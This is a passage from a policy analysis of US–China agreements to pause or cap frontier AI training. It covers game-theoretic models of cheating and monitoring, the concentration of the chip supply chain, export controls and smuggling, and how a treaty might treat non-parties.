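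Gan suggests that the agreement could require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In the model, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause that both countries keep by 32 percent. Applied to the 10 percent risk in the payoff table, the cut raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each country is willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Inspectors would have to verify the safety research too, but the change is still worthwhile if this adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

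Limiting the number of chips would stop the window from shrinking, because it shrinks as compute grows. Tom Davidson, who criticized Plan A for accumulating chips, proposed a version that does roughly this. Governments would ban new data centres but let companies improve their algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, a race could not speed up until companies had built more data centres. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative but prefers Plan A, because governments can destroy chips and cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. Kokotajlo also thinks that new methods are more likely than extra chips to break the techniques that keep AI under control, and that safer kinds of AI may need much more compute to run.

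### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower that does more of its own research depends less on copying, and its progress slows less as it catches up. If it had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would need 4.4 months to catch up. That is shorter than the critical window, so no agreement could start at Gan's cost of monitoring. At half that cost an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

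If the two countries begin with equally capable models, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once, and the other has time to respond only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan finds that an agreement between equals lasts until month 12.4 if a lead worth the first 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, and cannot start if a six-month lead is enough. An agreement also ends sooner if the follower expects to do badly in an open race, because it then has less to lose by cheating. If the leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, the agreement lasts until month 10.8 instead of 18.9.

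Plan A would probably produce near equals, because it aims partly to let other companies and countries catch up. The critic of Plan A in *AI 2040* put the American lead at perhaps eight months and was unsure whether it would grow or shrink. If Gan is right, the more the plan spreads AI, the less time either government has to respond to a breach. The plan compensates with public research logs, which should quickly reveal a breach at a declared site, and with the destruction of chips. Destroying every chip built since the agreement would restore most of the lost time in Gan's table, but it would not affect chips a government had hidden, and it depends on a threat that Kokotajlo admits might fail.

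### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the last dates as results of the chosen inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The payoffs are the most uncertain of those inputs. Gan sets the value of sole control over advanced AI at 4 for each country. With a value of 5, cooperation would end around month 14 under the same formulas, and with a value of 3, around month 30. Officials within one government could easily disagree by that much.

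The cost of monitoring in Gan's example is also arbitrary. Gan sets it at more than half of what cooperation is worth, whereas Kokotajlo's group expects verification hardware to add only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. If the group is right, Gan's dates are too early. But its estimate covers equipment at declared sites. Spending more may not improve a government's chance of finding a hidden building if nobody knows how to look for one, so the cost of detection may rise steeply just when the agreement needs better detection.

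Gan also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, and leaves out Coe and Vaynman's objection that inspectors may learn things that help the other side attack. Including that risk would have the same effect as raising the cost of monitoring. Gan's agreement fails from the start once the total cost passes 47, so a country that valued the secrets it would lose at three-quarters of the cost of monitoring would not join.

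The model assumes that every inspection finding is true and visible to everyone. Real inspectors would often have only suspicions, and a rival that waited for proof would lose some of its time to respond. The model also leaves out repeated renewals and bargaining, which could make cooperation easier by giving each side more to lose in the future.

Even when all of Gan's conditions hold, both countries might sign, pay for the monitoring and race anyway, because racing is each country's best choice if it expects the other to cheat. The conditions make it possible for an agreement to hold but do not guarantee that it will, and the model does not explain how two governments with a history of mutual suspicion would reach the better outcome, in which both comply.

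Gan also assumes that the leader has lost once the follower's models surpass the leader's frozen ones. Yet in the simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the level of top human experts first, in month 39.6, because the follower can no longer copy the leader's work and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace. The follower's breakout would be decisive only if it could use its temporary lead, for instance in a military or cyber operation, before the leader recovered.

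Gan's pause also freezes the leader at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A would wait until AI matched top human experts. In Gan's model, the same compute produces research ten times as fast at Plan A's stage. A secret project at that stage could therefore move much faster, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast for a pause in 2035.

### When the threat to race is empty

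The risks of catastrophe in Gan's payoff table are meant to reflect how governments see them, and they are low compared with those in the underlying simulation. In the simulation, racing from the start of the pause leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent if both countries keep a 36-month pause. This difference seems to make an overwhelming case for cooperation, but it also removes the penalty for cheating.

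After catching the follower, the leader must decide whether to restart. Restarting pays if

(1 − p₂)Z / 2 > extra cost of racing + (p₂ − p₁)Y,

where p₂ is the risk of catastrophe if both advance, p₁ the risk if only one does, Z the value of control and Y the value of survival. In the payoff table the left side is 1.2 and the right side 0.8. If p₂ is 80 percent, the left side falls to 0.4, while the extra cost of racing alone is 0.6. The leader would rather let the follower win than join a race that would probably end in disaster. The follower knows this, and no amount of monitoring deters it.

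Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. In Gan's simulation, the leader's threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. Something other than the threat would have to hold the agreement together for the first six months. If the risk of developing AI at full speed without a pause is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is credible from the first day. But the countries then have less to gain from pausing, and the agreement lasts only 0.1 months at Gan's cost of monitoring, or 5.3 months at half that cost.

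The benefit of a pause depends on whether the first country to finish can prevent the other's programme from causing a catastrophe. With a 24-month mutual pause, the simulated risk is 7 percent if it can. The risk is 79 percent if the other programme runs to the end, mostly because the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate. For the main results, Gan assumes that the winner can prevent the catastrophe.

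### Pausing or continuing under inspection

A defector gains a lead more slowly if its rivals may keep developing AI under verification than if they must stop completely. Suppose that a lead worth a year of full-speed progress is decisive, and that speeds are constant. A secret project running at full speed needs 12 months to gain that lead over a rival that has stopped, but 24 months over one that continues at half speed.

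Gan's model supports this argument where one country is clearly ahead. A leader that keeps 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research stays ahead of a racing follower permanently, because that share matches the follower's slow research. At 0.5 percent, with a quarter of its compute on safety, the leader falls behind after about 20 months. Even at 0.86 percent, the follower ends up almost level, and the leader has hardly any time to react. If the two countries had equal compute, the leader would have to move much faster to get the same protection.

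Unlike a pause, continued legal development brings both countries closer to a dangerous system. A defector then has less progress left to make, even if its head start is smaller, and more to copy. Gan finds that halving the rate of copying would lengthen the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months. Plan A's rule that companies publish their methods would tend to shorten it.

Inspectors would also have a harder job under verified development than during a pause, because they would have to tell permitted large training runs from forbidden ones instead of treating every large run as a violation. The verification chips that Aarne and Petrie propose could help, especially in stricter versions that would enforce agreed rules themselves. Aarne and Petrie expect that governments could introduce a basic system fairly quickly but that very high assurance would take longer, partly because each side would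 want to examine the design for hidden weaknesses.

Plan A uses both approaches. Until 2035 the legal projects continue, and the plan relies on them to stay ahead of any hidden project, which would have a tiny fraction of their compute. From 2035 the legal projects would pause for five years, and a hidden project could catch up. Letting the legal projects continue slowly would reduce that danger, but regulators would then be approving new training runs on systems as capable as the best human researchers.

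## The chip supply chain and the few states able to train frontier models

Gan's model of a pause has only two players, which is a reasonable simplification because developers in the United States and China train nearly all frontier models. This concentration also makes enforcement easier than it would be among many states.

*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) explains that states can sustain cooperation by answering each breach in kind, but only if they can identify the cheat, aim the punishment at it, and have enough reason to carry the punishment out. All three conditions become harder to meet as the number of states grows. If only two states can train frontier models and one discovers a forbidden run abroad, it has one obvious suspect. If thirty can, it may never learn who paid for the run. An injured state that resumes training in response punishes only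 its rival in the first case, but in the second it also punishes 28 states that kept their word. It also has more reason to act when there are only two, because it can't leave the punishment to another state.

Suppose each member of an agreement has a 5 percent chance of breaking it in a given year. The chance that everyone complies that year is 90 percent with two members and 36 percent with 20. If every member insisted on inspecting every other, two members would need two sets of inspections and 20 would need 380.

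### Who can train a frontier model

Since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which uses the same data. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are slower models. The estimates rely on customs records, so China's share could be somewhat higher if those records miss smuggled chips.

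The largest data centres are more concentrated still. In July 2026 more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction, only three of them in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). All the sites together amount to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of all deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. The Chinese company Huawei runs a site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with 7 percent of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 50 percent utilization, Horinger would need almost five months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and Colossus 2 would need about ten days.

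Other countries have some of the ingredients for frontier training. France has a developer, Mistral, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Still, Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Only two states can train frontier models, but many more could break a strict cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, proposes forbidding training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. A thousand H100s could do that much computation in about 46 days. At the paper's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a thousand would cost roughly $31 million, which almost any government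 could afford. Scher and colleagues also estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if only the United States and China paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese developers are much closer to the frontier than their share of compute suggests. The best Chinese model compared in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and modify its weights. Raschka calculated that Kimi was 93 days behind on 3 December, counting from when a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, first reached Kimi's score on a general index of ability. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

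In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compared models on cybersecurity tasks alone. The best open-weight model on those tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That gap is wider than the four-month average since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index.

Evaluations by two government institutes offer less support than these figures for the idea that Chinese models are weaker at hacking than at other tasks. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cybersecurity, so its gap in hacking was smaller than its overall gap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a cybersecurity gap of four to seven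 months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

These comparisons all use released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government deciding whether it could win a race would care most about those private models. Even so, China has stayed within months of the United States with about a seventh of its compute, helped by copying and efficient training. Controlling chips therefore gives less control over AI capability than the shares of compute suggest.

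### From lithography machine to finished chip

Most steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three suppliers. To make the processor, a lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. One such machine can weigh 165 tons, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

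TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make the processors designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It makes most of them in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory chips that are the most expensive part of the product. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In the last step, called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit. Packaging limited the supply of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory was probably the tightest constraint by the end of 2025.

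Design is the least concentrated step. By late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips and supplied more than 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Google was second, ahead of Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

| Step | Main suppliers | What inspectors could count | Effect of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lithography** | ASML | Machines, their locations and their spare parts | No new leading-edge factories; existing ones would decline slowly |
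| **Processors** | TSMC | Wafers started and finished | Fast, but would also stop phone and computer chips |
| **Memory** | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks shipped to each packaging plant | Fast, and mostly confined to AI chips |
| **Packaging** | TSMC | Every finished chip | Fast, and mostly confined to AI chips |
| **Design** | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Customers and the chips each one bought | Weak, since other firms could supply designs |

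Memory and packaging look like the best places to intervene. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. Halting packaging and memory production would therefore do relatively little damage to the rest of the electronics industry. Inspectors could also count almost every advanced AI chip at packaging plants in Taiwan. They could check that count against the supply of memory stacks, much as nuclear inspectors compare the uranium that enters a plant with what leaves it. Each H100 uses five stacks, so 50,000 missing stacks could mean that someone is secretly assembling 10,000 chips.

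Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking every new chip, and halting any factory that inspectors cannot track, would work today because frontier chips need plants too large and complex to build in secret. But they considered only technical feasibility, and a halt would be expensive for the places enforcing it. Epoch AI notes that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are now Asia's three most valuable companies, excluding state-owned firms. South Korea and Taiwan would pay much of the cost of an agreement between two larger powers, and would want something in return.

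### China's own chips

China has a second, smaller supply chain. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the processors. Huawei accounted for roughly 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines and relies on older equipment, so its manufacturing processes are several years behind TSMC's.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios gives Huawei about half a percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and about 1 percent in 2028. The much larger share in 2025 probably reflects both the difference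 between counting chips and counting compute and Huawei's use of stockpiled foreign parts. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China could supply, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. The think tank argues for keeping American export controls, but its estimate fits Epoch AI's figures.

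Even a small output of chips can support dangerous training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reports that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, mainly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. If Western chips were unavailable, these developers would presumably put up with the bad software.

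If China joined an agreement, inspectors would have to count chips at SMIC and Huawei as well as at TSMC, which would be more of the same kind of work. Chinese chips may be easier to find because they use more power. The Horinger site draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, twice as much as a site built with H100s, so a hidden project using Chinese chips would need twice the power and cooling for the same compute.

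### Chips and models already in circulation

A halt in chip production would leave customers with the chips they already own. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the compute sold each quarter has more recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, between 60 and 70 percent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old, and waiting a year to freeze production would let the total grow from about 44 million H100-equivalents to between 110 and 145 million.

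The existing chips would not quickly become useless either. Developers publish the last frontier model trained on a given chip design a median of about 3.9 years after the chip's release, and they move on mainly because better chips arrive. If better chips stopped arriving, owners would keep using the old ones until those failed.

Open-weight models spread ability without any transfer of chips. A state that has never trained a large model can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, start about three months behind the public frontier, and use its compute only for further training. No inspector can recall the file once people have copied it. China matters more than the United States as a source of these models, because the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. An agreement that capped training but let developers publish the weights of their strongest permitted models would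 keep increasing the number of states worth monitoring.

More efficient training has the same effect. Even if the compute needed falls threefold each year, which is the older estimate, a run that takes 100,000 H100s in late 2026 would take about 1,200 in late 2030. Many companies and universities already own that many.

### Taiwan's legal status

Taiwan has the chip factories that inspectors would most need to visit, but it probably could not sign the treaty. China claims it as its territory, most governments do not recognize it as a state, and it is not a member of the United Nations. China would object to a text that treated Taiwan as a country, and Taiwan's government would object to one that treated it as a Chinese province.

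Diplomats have worked around Taiwan's disputed status before. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and China is also a member. IAEA inspectors check Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that involves the United States, although Taiwan does not belong to the agency. An AI agreement could copy either formula, and TSMC could admit inspectors under a contract.

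A war or blockade would be a more serious problem. It would stop most of the world's production of AI chips at once, but it would also destroy the trust that joint inspections depend on. China would have strong economic reasons to avoid either. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the American economy to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

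### A veto for two states and a weapon for one

Because so few states can train frontier models, a violator would be easier to identify but harder to condemn. Under the Iran deal, five of the eight participants could order Iran to admit inspectors. In an agreement that depends on the United States and China, no majority can overrule either of them, because the agreement ends if one leaves. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose starting with a governing council of just those two countries. They argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties must approve a change. But either country could also block any change it dislikes, including a response to a finding that it had cheated.

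China has a further reason for distrust, because ASML, TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia are all based in the United States or in places that rely on it for their defence. In *The Compute Coalition*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. A Chinese official who read this would find it hard to believe that Washington wanted the same companies to serve as neutral checkpoints.

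Sanctions that cut off new chips would freeze the present ratio of about seven to one in America's favour, so the threat would deter China far more than the United States. China could retaliate to some extent by restricting exports of rare earth metals, as it did during a trade dispute in 2025. It refines most of the world's supply, and chipmaking equipment needs them. But restricting exports would hurt many industries and slow AI only indirectly.

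The two governments could reduce the imbalance by giving Chinese and American inspectors equal access to the packaging plants and requiring both governments to approve the number of chips made each year. The United States would give up an advantage that it alone now holds. Without a concession like this, China is more likely to speed up work on its own supply chain, which it began building after American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC.

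### How long the advantage may last

The supply chain will probably stay concentrated until about 2030. Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei's output at about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei hopes to catch up on the quality of each chip by stacking circuits vertically, but its Ascend chips will not use this method until 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks China's own factories could not match the compute of three million Nvidia H200 chips before 2028 or 2029. Some analysts expect China to build its own extreme ultraviolet machines after 2030. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production could bring these dates forward.

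The number of states able to train dangerous systems may grow sooner, because it depends on old chips, published models and better methods as well as new factories. If Scher and colleagues are right that the next developer is a couple of years behind China, an agreement signed by two states in 2027 would need to bind or restrain a third by about 2029. TSMC might still package nearly every new AI chip by then, but a state with enough old chips would not need to buy new ones.

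## Denying chips to states outside an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to cap AI training, a third state could train above the cap without violating the agreement, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. The third state would benefit from whatever safety the parties' restraint produced without limiting its own training, and it might overtake them while they kept to the cap. It would also have no duty to admit inspectors.

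*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note on a proposed plastics treaty, identifies two difficulties: giving outsiders a reason to join, and stopping them from benefiting from commitments they have not made. Because a few firms in a few countries make nearly all of the chips, parties to an AI agreement could address both difficulties by refusing to sell to outsiders. This would slow an outsider that wanted to train a dangerous system, and it would make membership valuable to the many governments that want chips for ordinary services and have no frontier developer to protect.

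Denying chips to states outside an agreement is meant to slow their AI development and to persuade them to join. These aims can conflict. A complete and permanent cut-off slows an outsider most, but it gives that state no reason to join, because joining would not restore its access to chips.

### The ozone treaty

The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. As the OECD pointed out in 1997, these chemicals do the same damage wherever they escape, so a country that kept making them could undo part of what the others had achieved.

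The parties to the Montreal Protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals with states that had not joined. They stopped imports from outsiders first, in 1990, and exports later. They also listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and most parties stopped importing those from outsiders too. An outsider could be exempted from the ban if it submitted data showing that it kept to the limits.

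The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade ban made the treaty self-enforcing, meaning that states joined and complied out of self-interest. A simplified version of the argument uses three quantities. Let v be the value to a state of trade in the restricted goods, b the cost of accepting the treaty's limits, and s the share of that trade that lies with members. Outside the treaty the state trades only with other outsiders and keeps (1 − s)v. Inside, it trades only with members and gets sv − b. It does better to join when

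s ≥ 1/2 + b / (2v).

If v is 10 and b is 2, a state joins once members account for 60 percent of its trade. Each new member raises that share for the other states, so either hardly any join or nearly all do. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol made the first outcome less likely by delaying the treaty's start until at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. If b is larger than v, a state won't join however many others do.

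A trade ban also hurts the states that impose it, so outsiders may doubt that they will go through with it. Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol's ban was credible because it protected the parties' own cuts in ozone-depleting substances. Without it, factories would have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to the members.

The record is consistent with Barrett's argument. The OECD counted 163 ratifications by 1997, and every UN member had ratified by 2009. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, mainly to protect those exports. Taiwan could not join but kept the limits.

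States also joined for other reasons. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Compliance was also cheap for rich countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and yield more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. The parties rarely had to carry out the threat, so it is hard to say how many states it persuaded. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the ban's main purpose had been to attract members or to stop factories from moving.

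So b in the formula was small for most states. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power would put b much higher, perhaps above the value of any chips it could buy.

AI would also be harder to stop at a border. According to UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*, the parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with the controlled chemicals but no longer containing them, and decided that this was not feasible. It would be similarly difficult to ban programs written by a model that a state outside the agreement had trained above the cap, because they would look like any other programs.

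### American chip controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the best current evidence on whether denying chips slows a state's AI development. They provide little evidence on whether it persuades states to join an agreement, because the United States has not offered to lift them in return for a limit on AI.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the US rules on chip exports. Epoch AI describes how they changed up to 2025, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) covers changes into 2026.

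| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Commerce requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to China |
| **October 2023** | Commerce tightens the limits, which now cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay under the first ones |
| **January 2025** | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that nobody ever enforces |
| **April 2025** | Commerce requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then reverses this in July |
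| **December 2025** | President Trump allows sales of the H200, a faster chip than the H100, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds |
| **January 2026** | Commerce begins to review H200 applications case by case |
| **May 2026** | Commerce confirms that the rules cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| **November 2026** | Commerce requires licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

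A sharp limit gives companies a reason to design products that fall just below it. Nvidia sold China the H800, a chip modified to stay under US export limits, until the United States revised those limits in 2023, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. Limits in an AI treaty would give chip designers the same incentive, so someone would need the power to revise the limits quickly.

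The later changes show how tempting it is for a seller to relax its own ban. Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 in six months, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), which cites a US House committee.

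Few of the chips that the US approved for export to China arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 had arrived by November. That is less than 5 percent of the chips approved, although the approvals also covered chips made by AMD.

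Licence conditions and delivery times may explain part of the shortfall, but the Chinese government also discouraged purchases. It was encouraging a boycott of American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a report by the American think tank CSIS. China had also restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales to resume in 2025. An offer of chips gives a government little reason to join an agreement if it is trying not to depend on the seller.

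### Smuggling and renting

Chinese companies have also obtained chips that Washington never approved. Epoch AI used two methods to reach its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025. Its researchers added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate channels, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000. They also estimated how many sellers operate in China's grey market and how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000. Both results have wide ranges, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent had been discovered.

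Trade records are also consistent with chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities and research institutes. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and still banned generation of chips, in Chinese AI models.

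Smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's compute but about a third of China's, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after the discovery of banned chips in a state-owned network, described in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair as a description of the whole market, but smuggling on that scale can supply much of the compute that a state outside an agreement needs.

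Counting chips after a sale has proved difficult even for their manufacturer. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company and could not find about 50,000 of them, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

Megaspeed's acknowledged business was renting chips in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. This was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, controls that blocked both would have left Chinese developers with little more than half of the compute they have.

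Chinese companies may also have used foreign subsidiaries to buy Blackwell chips without a licence. Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) reports that American officials feared they had. However, Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether the loophole had existed. If it did, it stayed open for about 18 months.

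The US rule on renting chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires data centres to check who owns and controls their customers. A data centre that already supplies large amounts of compute to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips themselves.

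### How far the controls slowed Chinese developers

China has added about a seventh as much new compute as the United States, and export controls on chips probably explain much of the gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the controls because Huawei will not be able to make up the difference for years.

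Chinese models have nevertheless stayed within three to seven months of comparable American ones. By the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, having a seventh of the compute should make research about 4.6 times slower, so a lag of a few months looks small. One explanation is that the controls did slow China's own research, but copying American work made up for most of the loss. Gan's model fits this explanation, but it assumes that most of a follower's progress comes from copying.

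If copying explains the small gap, denying chips would work better under an agreement than it has in a race. Once the parties stopped, an outsider would have little new to copy and would have to rely mostly on its own slower research. It could still copy whatever the parties had already published.

Critics say the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry sooner. CSIS cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say further American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips. The Chinese government has an interest in discouraging the controls, but the experts' prediction is plausible, because a company that cannot rely on foreign chips has good reason to accept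 worse domestic ones.

Chinese chipmakers' rising share of their home market is weak evidence that export controls have sped up China's self-reliance. If Chinese buyers took 100 foreign chips and 50 domestic ones, the domestic share would be a third. If the foreign chips then fell to 50, the share would rise to half with no increase in Chinese production. China also set out to replace foreign semiconductors years before the 2022 controls. The controls probably brought forward some investment, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia in 2028. Faster self-reliance would matter most to an agreement intended to last well into the 2030s.

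### Non-parties in the 2025 draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and his colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty that would, from the start, allow only its parties to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. An international technical body would track every transfer.

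| Item | Sale to a non-party | Sale to another party |
|---|---|---|
| **AI chips** | Normally refused | Normally approved |
| **Tools for making AI chips** | Normally refused | Only if the United States and China both agree |
| **Other advanced chips and the tools for making them** | Only with authorization | Unrestricted |

The draft treats chipmaking tools more strictly than chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for much longer. Under looser rules, a state could join, build a chip industry with imported tools and then withdraw. Even a sale between friendly parties would therefore depend on the risk of the buyer leaving.

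The draft's provision on other advanced chips could put more pressure on outsiders than its ban on AI chips. It covers any chip made with a process at least as fine as 28 nanometres, including the processors in most recent phones and laptops. The draft does not specify which requests for these chips should be approved. If the technical body approved nearly all of them, an outsider would lose little. If it refused many, ordinary people would suffer for their government's decision, and the parties' own manufacturers would lose customers.

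Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member states, because inspectors would monitor those chips for forbidden training. The drafters mention that member states could also end this access, or stop outsiders from using AI models online. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips, but only this proposal covers other advanced chips and outsiders' use of the cloud.

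Renting computing power would let a state outside the agreement run its hospitals and businesses on AI without owning chips it could misuse. But the more it can rent, the less it gains by joining. Monitors would also have to work out which jobs belong together, not just inspect each one, because a customer could split a training run among several providers and use several names.

### A small outsider and a large one

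A small state with no chip industry and 1,000 H100s would need about three years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With 10,000 H100s it would need 116 days, and the extra 9,000 would cost about $280 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford. A successful ban on sales would therefore delay completion of the run by more than two and a half years.

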